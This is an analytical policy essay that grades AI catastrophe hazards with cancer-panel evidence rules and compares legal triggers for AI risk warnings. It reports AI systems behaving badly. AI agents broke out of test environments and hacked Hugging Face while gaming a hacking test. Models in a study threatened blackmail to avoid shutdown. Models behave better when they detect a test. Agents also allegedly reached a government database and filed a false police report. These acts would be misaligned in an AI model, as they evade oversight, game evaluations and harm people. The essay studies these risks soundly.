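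The argument about mechanism is also fairly strong. Hospitals, banks and power grids depend on software with undiscovered flaws, and a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent that finds them. The main uncertainty is defence, since a system's owner can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Limited evidence from incidents and sufficient evidence from tests make large cyberattacks a probable hazard.

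### Help with biological weapons

Nobody has documented a mass-casualty biological attack in which AI gave decisive help, so the evidence from incidents is inadequate. However, a randomised trial has tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 had access to the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters cannot explain the result.

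The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). This result is reassuring, but it does not show that AI gives no help. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

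The number of people needed in each group to detect a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate is roughly:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² = 250

The two numbers in the first bracket correspond to a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial had fewer than a third of the required number of people.

Other results weakly suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis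 after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial also tested beginners working alone. A trained biologist might gain more from AI, because she would recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills, or she might gain less, because she would need less help. The evidence from controlled tests is therefore limited at best.

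The evidence for a mechanism comes mainly from written tests, in which leading models have outperformed experts on laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Like experiments on cells in a dish, such tests may not predict what happens in practice. In the trial, the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and wrong lists of materials. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. They find it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back.

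Help with biological weapons is a possible hazard if the written tests count as strong evidence of a mechanism, and not classifiable if they count as limited evidence. "Strong" seems slightly better justified, because expert advice would remove one obstacle even if others remained. A clear positive result from a larger trial would support a rating of "probable", much as strong evidence from human cells does at IARC.

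### Loss of control over AI systems

Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. They noted that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

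The Hugging Face breach happened five months later. OpenAI regained control, so the breach was at most a small and temporary example of losing control. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the agents pursued something other than what their developers wanted. The behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

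Most of what outsiders know about those earlier months comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A cancer panel would treat the evidence on the week of the attack as independently reviewed and the evidence on the earlier months as a company study with restricted data.

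People who worry about loss of control mostly fear a system that pursues an ordinary goal by means nobody approved, as these agents did. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass a hacking test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later review by METR and Redwood put more emphasis on the agents' attempts to find out how the test was scored. Sceptics can point out that the agents had no wish to hurt anyone, and both accounts rule out a deliberate rebellion, but the hazard does not require malice.

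OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, customers face less danger than the breach suggests. However, the agents were running inside the company without those safeguards, and a system can escape from a laboratory before anyone sells it.

Researchers have also tried to provoke such behaviour in tests, but the evidence from these is limited. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Several models threatened to expose him in most runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so the test is a poor guide to how often this would happen in an ordinary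 office.

The same is true of the evidence about mechanism. An AI system with almost any goal would plausibly benefit from more access and fewer interruptions, and the Hugging Face agents did seek more access to do well on a test. But a lasting loss of control also requires a system to resist people who know about the problem and are trying to stop it.

Some researchers expect self-improvement to supply that ability. If AI systems could design better AI systems, which then designed still better ones, their abilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers this possibility, and its co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were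 divided about whether it could happen. Some existing systems can propose and test changes to their own code, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), but this does not demonstrate self-sustaining acceleration.

With limited evidence of all three kinds, lasting loss of control is a possible hazard.

### Human extinction

Human extinction would leave nobody to record it, and no ethical experiment could test whether AI would cause it, so the evidence consists of arguments rather than direct observations. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes the most common one, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI agents until a system with the wrong goals can hack, acquire resources or build weapons faster than anyone can respond.

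Evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control gives some support to parts of this argument, but there is almost no evidence for the last part, that AI could cause human extinction. A disaster that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 800 million alive. To cause extinction, a system would have to find and kill the survivors, or make the planet uninhabitable, while they tried to stop it. Supporters answer that a system much more intelligent than people might find a way that people cannot foresee, which may be true but is not evidence that such a way exists.

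Evidence from incidents and tests is inadequate and evidence about mechanism is limited, so extinction is not classifiable. As with IARC's Group 3, this does not mean extinction is unlikely.

### What experts predict

IARC asks experts to judge evidence but does not count their opinions as evidence. Forecasts about AI should likewise not affect the grades. Many of the forecasters have read about the incidents and tests already being graded, so adding their forecasts to the evidence would count it twice. But a legislature that wants a probability for the cost formula has little besides these forecasts to use.

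The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research project that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. It asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The latest round took place in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent.

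The answers varied enormously. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 49 per cent put the probability below 10 per cent and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. AI Impacts had sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at leading venues, and only about a tenth responded. Suppose that people who ignored the invitation were half as likely as respondents to give an answer of at least 10 per cent. The share of all those invited who would give such an answer would then be:

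0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 25.5 = 28 per cent

The survey could also have missed worried people. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of only 5 per cent in 2023, so the median appears to have doubled in a year. But respondents tend to choose round numbers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. If that share rises from just under half to just over half, the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent even if few people have changed their minds.

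Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording of the 2023 survey. Wording clearly can matter, since two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The extinction question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of power that people might survive, so a respondent who thinks extinction almost impossible could still answer 20 per cent.

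The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a narrower question. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
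|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, so that AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress is rapid, the figure for 2100 is five times as high and the figure for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Panel members also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would come first and persuade governments to act. The institute's summary gives only medians, so it doesn't show how much the experts' estimates varied.

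The institute had measured that spread more directly in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them look for the reasons. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

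A gap this large can come from fairly ordinary disagreements. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen in turn: AI becomes capable enough, it acquires dangerous goals, it escapes control, and people fail to stop it. Someone who gives each step a 67 per cent chance, if the earlier ones have happened, will reach:

0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 20 per cent

Someone who gives each of the four steps a 19 per cent chance will reach an overall probability of 0.13 per cent. Evidence that settled only one step would still leave the two people's estimates far apart.

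A 2025 study of 272 experts produced much more alarming figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they put 18 of 24 risks above 10 per cent for a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

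1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far less pessimistic about a similar question. Its median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these answers imply a probability of about 16 per cent by 2031, even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

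Part of the difference arises because some of the 24 risks overlap, and because losses from unemployment or environmental damage need not come from a single event. People who rate many risks one at a time also tend to give probabilities whose sum is too high. The 10 per cent figures from the 272 experts should be corrected for this before they go into a cost formula.

Individual researchers at AI companies have given some of the highest estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites an estimate of about 50 per cent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also cites an estimate of 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.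 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no figure but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

These people know systems that outsiders have not seen, which is a reason to listen to them, but they are not a random sample. SMARTmania reports that the organisers of the interviews in which Irving spoke found people through their own contacts and acknowledged that safety teams were overrepresented. Selection can make a large difference. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the median audience member put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure in 2023.

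Researchers also worry about AI risks other than catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. After the Hugging Face breach, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving system could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found this very plausible and 7.8 per cent not at all plausible. The poll is too small to show whether the breach changed anyone's mind.

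### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Toxicologists can measure a dose in milligrams, but AI has no equivalent unit. The computing power used to train a model gives some indication of its abilities, as an agent's permissions do of its opportunities, but neither has a known relationship to harm, so nobody could use them to calculate a safe harbor level. Toxicologists also infer the effects of small doses from those of large ones, whereas AI catastrophe researchers must infer the possibility of a very large harm from small incidents.

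There is no useful base rate either. Nearly four years passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the autumn of 2026 without an AI catastrophe. If the annual probability had been a constant 20 per cent, the chance of four quiet years would still have been:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41 per cent

The quiet years therefore rule out very little. They say even less about future systems with abilities that no system had in those years.

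Benzene's chemical structure has not changed since 1980, so old studies of it are still relevant. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer ones. A panel that took about a year for each evaluation, as IARC does, would often grade AI systems that developers had already replaced, although its findings on mechanisms might stay relevant for longer.

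AI models may also recognise that they are in a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 made its threat in 55 per cent of runs in which its written reasoning treated the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs in which it treated the situation as a test. The difference does not prove that the model's belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not assign that belief at random. But it suggests that a model may behave well in a test mainly because it recognises the test, a problem that does not arise when researchers test whether a chemical causes tumours in rats.

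This problem weakens reassuring results about loss of control more than results about skill. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere, but one that completes a difficult attack has the skill, whatever it has inferred about the test.

### The grades

The table grades the four hazards using IARC's rules for combining evidence. The last two columns give the grades that a reasonable sceptic and a reasonable worried expert might choose, with the reasons.

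| Hazard | Incidents | Tests | Mechanism | Grade | A sceptic's grade | A worried expert's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattacks | Limited | Sufficient | Strong | Probable | Possible: simulated networks lacked defenders, and defenders can use AI too | Known: real break-ins show the mechanism at work outside the laboratory, as blood tests did for PFOA |
| Help with biological weapons | Inadequate | Limited | Strong | Possible | Not classifiable: the trial found no significant benefit, and written tests do not measure laboratory skill | Probable: the trial was too small and its models are out of date, yet the AI group still got further |
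| Lasting loss of control | Limited | Limited | Limited | Possible | Not classifiable: the agents were chasing a test score with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI stopped them | Probable: agents have now evaded controls both in tests and in a real company |
| Human extinction | Inadequate | Inadequate | Limited | Not classifiable | Not classifiable: the argument needs several steps that nobody has observed | Possible: each step follows from abilities that AI systems already have or are gaining |

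## Which threshold could govern an AI catastrophe warning

A shopper can avoid the risk described in a cancer warning on weedkiller by not buying the bottle, but cancelling a chatbot subscription would not protect a user from an AI catastrophe. One subscription is also too small a share of a developer's income to change its plans. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About 340 million people would have to pay $20 a month for a year to match that amount.

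A catastrophe warning would therefore have to reach people with some power over developers, such as voters, regulators, investors and the developers' own staff. State laws already direct information to some of them. New York will require developers to give regulators confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026). A new Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of anonymised internal reports of catastrophic risk.

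How much evidence a warning needs depends partly on its audience. A regulator who receives a weak signal can investigate it quietly, so a false alarm does little harm. A public warning is harder to take back, and voters cannot check it themselves. Existing law and practice offer at least six possible triggers, which would produce very different warnings.

### Agencies, panels and suspicion

A legislature could require a warning once several named public agencies agree that AI poses a hazard. At present this rule would not produce a warning about any of the four hazards graded earlier (large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, lasting loss of control and human extinction). The UK AI Security Institute publishes test results but does not classify hazards, and few other governments have a comparable body. Official opinion has also had little time to settle. *Automated Decision Systems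 and Frontier Models*, a May 2025 background paper by staff of the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, described the risks of frontier models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic or even existential. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fourteen months after the paper came out.

Large cyberattacks are the hazard on which agencies are most likely to agree first. The warning might then read:

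> Public agencies in three countries have found that AI systems of this type could carry out cyberattacks that kill many people.

US judges want a scientific consensus, so this warning would have a fair chance in court if the agencies had found a risk to the public. If they had found only a hazard, it could fail as the acrylamide warning did, even though three agencies supported that one. The larger drawback is delay, because agencies would probably agree only after a serious attack. A warning that late might be acceptable for cyberattacks but would be useless for an irreversible event.

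A single independent panel could act sooner. If the law required a warning for every hazard graded "probable" or higher, the grades proposed earlier would trigger one for large cyberattacks only. If "possible" were enough, help with biological weapons and loss of control would need warnings too. Extinction would not need one under either rule. For cyberattacks, the law could require this text:

> An independent scientific panel has classified AI systems of this type as a probable cause of large cyberattacks. The classification describes the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk.

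California's attempts to attribute its glyphosate warning to IARC failed in *Wheat Growers*, and a company challenging an AI warning would cite that precedent. The state could answer that most agencies had contradicted IARC, whereas no agency has contradicted the AI panel. But many reputable scientists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and a judge may treat their doubts as a controversy. The panel would also be hard to staff, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, and a conflict-of-interest rule like IARC's would bar them from voting.

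The EU's approach to chemicals suggests a third trigger, with separate wording for suspected hazards. A label could carry a phrase for each one:

> May enable large cyberattacks. Suspected of helping people to make biological weapons. Suspected of being able to escape human control.

A warning that followed the EU's model would still omit extinction, because that model requires at least limited evidence from people or animals, and neither incidents nor tests provide any evidence of extinction.

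This label would probably fail in the United States, because a state that prints "suspected" concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus. It would do better in the EU, where judges mainly check whether the experts considered all the relevant factors. Readers might still misjudge the label, as they can misjudge the EU's two cancer phrases, and with AI the weaker phrase could apply to the more frightening hazard.

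### The developer's own finding

OpenAI and Anthropic define levels of danger for their models and specify in advance which safeguards each level requires. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

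OpenAI took the same approach to hacking in 2026. In February, as a precaution, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the more serious "Critical" level. On 1 September, 25 days after that precautionary statement, it classified Astra as its first model at that level.

"Cannot be ruled out" is a very low threshold because it puts the burden on the evidence of safety. EFSA used similar reasoning when it stopped regarding titanium dioxide as a safe food additive. A law that adopted the developers' practice could compel a sentence such as:

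> In its tests, the developer could not rule out that this model, without its safeguards, would help beginners to make biological weapons.

Developers generally assess what a model could do before they add filters, so a warning that left out the phrase "without its safeguards" would exaggerate the danger to the public.

This trigger would require warnings about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and only for particular models. It would not cover extinction, since neither company has a danger level for it. OpenAI's framework also has no general level for loss of control, although it tracks self-improvement, which might lead to loss of control.

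This is probably the easiest of the six product warnings to defend in court, because anyone can check the sentence against the developer's published report and the state does not have to prove that the danger is real. The federal judge who upheld New York's reporting requirement for social media companies reasoned in much the same way about company policies. Pao and colleagues describe another encouraging case, in which a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, though xAI, the developer that sued, has appealed. The Ninth Circuit's decision against California's social media reporting requirement would help a developer challenge the warning. A developer could also argue that putting the sentence on every user's screen turns a cautious technical judgement into an alarm.

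However, the developer would control the trigger. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, but concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A different definition of that threshold could have led to a different conclusion. A company could also raise its thresholds to avoid a warning. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. New York will at least require developers to publish material changes to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days. A warning law would need to go further and set both the danger levels and the tests itself.

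The same trigger could also produce too many warnings. Anthropic told investors that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). If developers stop trusting reassuring tests, they will be able to rule out few hazards. Every advanced model might then carry the same warning, and users would learn as little from it as Californians learn from the hazard warnings posted in car parks.

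### What investors have to be told

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the material factors that make investing in them risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a manufacturer had denied being in merger talks while they were under way. It argued that such talks are not material until the parties agree on price and structure. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

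The Court has also refused to demand statistical proof. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company had received reports that people lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The justices unanimously held that the reports could still be material, partly because doctors and regulators act on such evidence. This threshold is well below IARC's "sufficient evidence".

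Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning concerns systems that lack adequate safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or allow them a high degree of autonomy (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic also described cyberattacks, biological misuse and models that act outside its control. Materiality is therefore the only one of the six triggers that has produced a warning about all four hazards.

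Reuters found that few companies, if any, had warned investors that their technology could cause human extinction. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had gone public four months earlier, so it presumably gave no comparable warning about much the same technology. Companies decide for themselves what is material, at least until they are sued, so two developers can reach different conclusions.

Materiality also leaves out most of the harm, because it concerns what investors would lose. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Suppose a catastrophe would make the shares worthless. If its probability is 10 per cent, the expected loss is:

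0.1 × $1.5 trillion = $150 billion

If the probability is 0.08 per cent, the expected loss is $1.2 billion. That is less than a thousandth of the company's value, and ordinary trading moves share prices by more every day. The deaths of 800 million people would not change either result, since shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. A lesser incident may matter more to them because it is more likely. Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

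A sentence that follows this logic would concern money:

> Our shares could lose all their value if our models, or a competitor's, contributed to a mass-casualty attack or escaped human control.

A US court would almost certainly allow a mandatory warning to investors, because judges have long accepted that companies must give investors information. The exceptions involve statements with little connection to investment. In 2014, for example, a federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies state whether their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance war in central Africa.

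Investors may not read the warning. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. At 240 words a minute, it would take almost five hours to read. Prospectuses accumulate warnings because a company that leaves out a risk may be sued if the risk materialises, while a company that includes a remote one loses little. Californian products accumulate warnings for the same reason.

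Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price of $83. Investors may still have considered the warning, which Reuters had reported in September and which the offer price may already have reflected. They may have thought catastrophe unlikely, or reasoned that their losses would not matter if humanity went extinct. Selling the shares would not protect an investor from the catastrophe, so she has little reason to act on the warning unless she wants to influence the company.

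A developer's frank warnings can also be used against it in court. On 12 November four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to restrain five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and alleges that AI agents also gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the groups rely partly on executives' remarks about catastrophe. If such suits succeed, lawyers will advise executives to say less in public.

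Securities law, however, encourages disclosure when a company has told a regulator something worse than it told the public. Pao and colleagues describe a suit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise, after one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a fuller account. The judge compared the two versions and let key claims proceed. The risk assessments that developers must now file with states could serve as a similar check on what they tell investors.

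### Expected cost

The final trigger, the cost formula, requires a warning when a hazard's probability exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M is the benefit of warning about a real hazard. For a catastrophe, M depends heavily on the chance that a warning would prevent it.

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and that each death counts as a loss of $1 million. The total loss is $800 trillion. Suppose also that a false alarm would cost $100 million. If the warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, M is $80 billion and the threshold is:

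0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 80) = 0.125 per cent

The table repeats this for other assumptions about the warning's effect. The two probabilities are median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, one for 2030 with slow AI progress and one for 2100 with rapid progress.

| Chance that the warning prevents the catastrophe | M | Threshold | Low estimate (0.08%) | High estimate (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
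| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.8 billion | 11% | No warning | No warning |
| 1 in 10,000 | $80 billion | 0.125% | No warning | Warning |
| 1 in 1,000 | $800 billion | 0.0125% | Warning | Warning |

Some published figures are higher. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That figure would exceed the threshold in every row, though he was describing a wider range of outcomes, including the destabilisation of society.

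Experts argue mostly about the probability of catastrophe, but the warning's effect, M, matters just as much in this calculation. Nobody has measured M, so one chance in a million and one in a thousand are both guesses. If a warning made developers race faster by drawing attention to how powerful their models were, M would be negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the warning.

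The formula can also require warnings about the hazards with the weakest evidence and not about better-supported ones. Suppose a large cyberattack would cost $100 billion and a warning again has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it. M is then $10 million, and the threshold is 91 per cent. The institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event of roughly this size by 2050. That is below the threshold, so the law would not require a warning about cyberattacks, although it would require one about the death of a tenth of humanity. In practice a warning may work better against cyberattacks, because a bank that reads it can repair its software. If the warning had a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would fall to 9 per cent.

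An honest sentence under this trigger would have to report the forecasts:

In 2026, a panel's median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

Each number is accurate, but a company would argue that the warning as a whole presents speculation as measurement, and most judges would probably agree. The Ninth Circuit has left open whether a severe enough harm could justify requiring an accurate but controversial statement. Even if it could, a judge could strike the warning down because the state can publish the forecasts itself.

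The table below compares the six triggers.

| Trigger | Hazards that would need a warning now | Natural audience | Prospects in a US court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among agencies | None | Voters | Fair, if the agencies find a risk |
| Panel grade of "probable" or higher | Cyberattacks | Voters, regulators | Poor |
| "Suspected" tier | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Regulators | Very poor |
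| Developer's own finding | Cyberattacks and biological weapons, for some models | Regulators, staff, customers | Best of the product warnings |
| Materiality | All four, if the company considers them material | Investors | Very good, in securities filings |
| Expected cost | Depends on the warning's assumed effect | Voters | Poor |

### How AI statutes describe the evidence

Legislatures have already set evidence thresholds for frontier AI, though mostly for reports and safety measures. The table gives the wording in three laws. New York amended its RAISE Act before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table includes the original text because its test was different.

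| Law | Harm | Evidence wording |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A "foreseeable and material risk" |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | An "unreasonable risk"; for some incidents, "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's |
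| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects; experts may raise an alert if they have "reason to suspect" a risk |

None of these laws requires a past catastrophe or sets a minimum probability. "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, but a worried expert can foresee nearly any step in the argument for extinction. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, though SB 53 does not say how small a trivial risk must be. New York's original word, "unreasonable", would have required judging whether a model's benefits justified its dangers. This test had greater consequences than the others, because the original bill barred developers from releasing a model that failed it.

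California requires stronger evidence for some incident reports than for a risk assessment. For instance, a developer must report that a model deceived it to escape its controls only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face agents evaded controls during a test of their hacking skills, so lawyers could argue about whether such behaviour qualifies. California generally allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York will allow 72 hours.

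The EU comes closest to a "suspected" tier. An independent scientific panel can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects, without having to prove, that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. But the alert goes to officials and does not put a warning label on the model.

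SB 53 also provides most of what a warning based on the developer's own finding would need. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A legislature could require the developer to display one sentence from these summaries where the public will see it. That sentence would be more likely to face a constitutional challenge than a long document on a website.

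### Whether to wait for better evidence

The low thresholds in these laws are disputed. The first International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., January 2025) described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared or the harm may have become impossible to prevent.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), want evidence to guide AI policy but accept that governments may have to act before it is complete. Much of their programme aims to produce more evidence by encouraging developers to test models before release, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitoring harms after release. In an earlier proposal, Bommasani and others suggested that governments agree in advance which policies they would adopt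 if particular capabilities or harms appeared, and a warning trigger is a rule of this kind.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of demands for evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that the available evidence gives a biased picture of the dangers, because companies hold much of the data and choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of harms that have never occurred. They compare calls to wait for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. They recommend 15 regulatory goals that would produce evidence, including incident reports, independent risk assessments and whistleblower protections.

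Both groups would make developers disclose more, and neither thinks a regulator should have to wait for a disaster. They differ mainly on what to assume while evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument about disclosure, since it is unreasonable to demand evidence from critics when only the company can collect it. Their argument supports a public warning less well, because a mistaken warning mostly spreads a false belief, while a duty to report incidents produces information even if the danger turns out not to exist.

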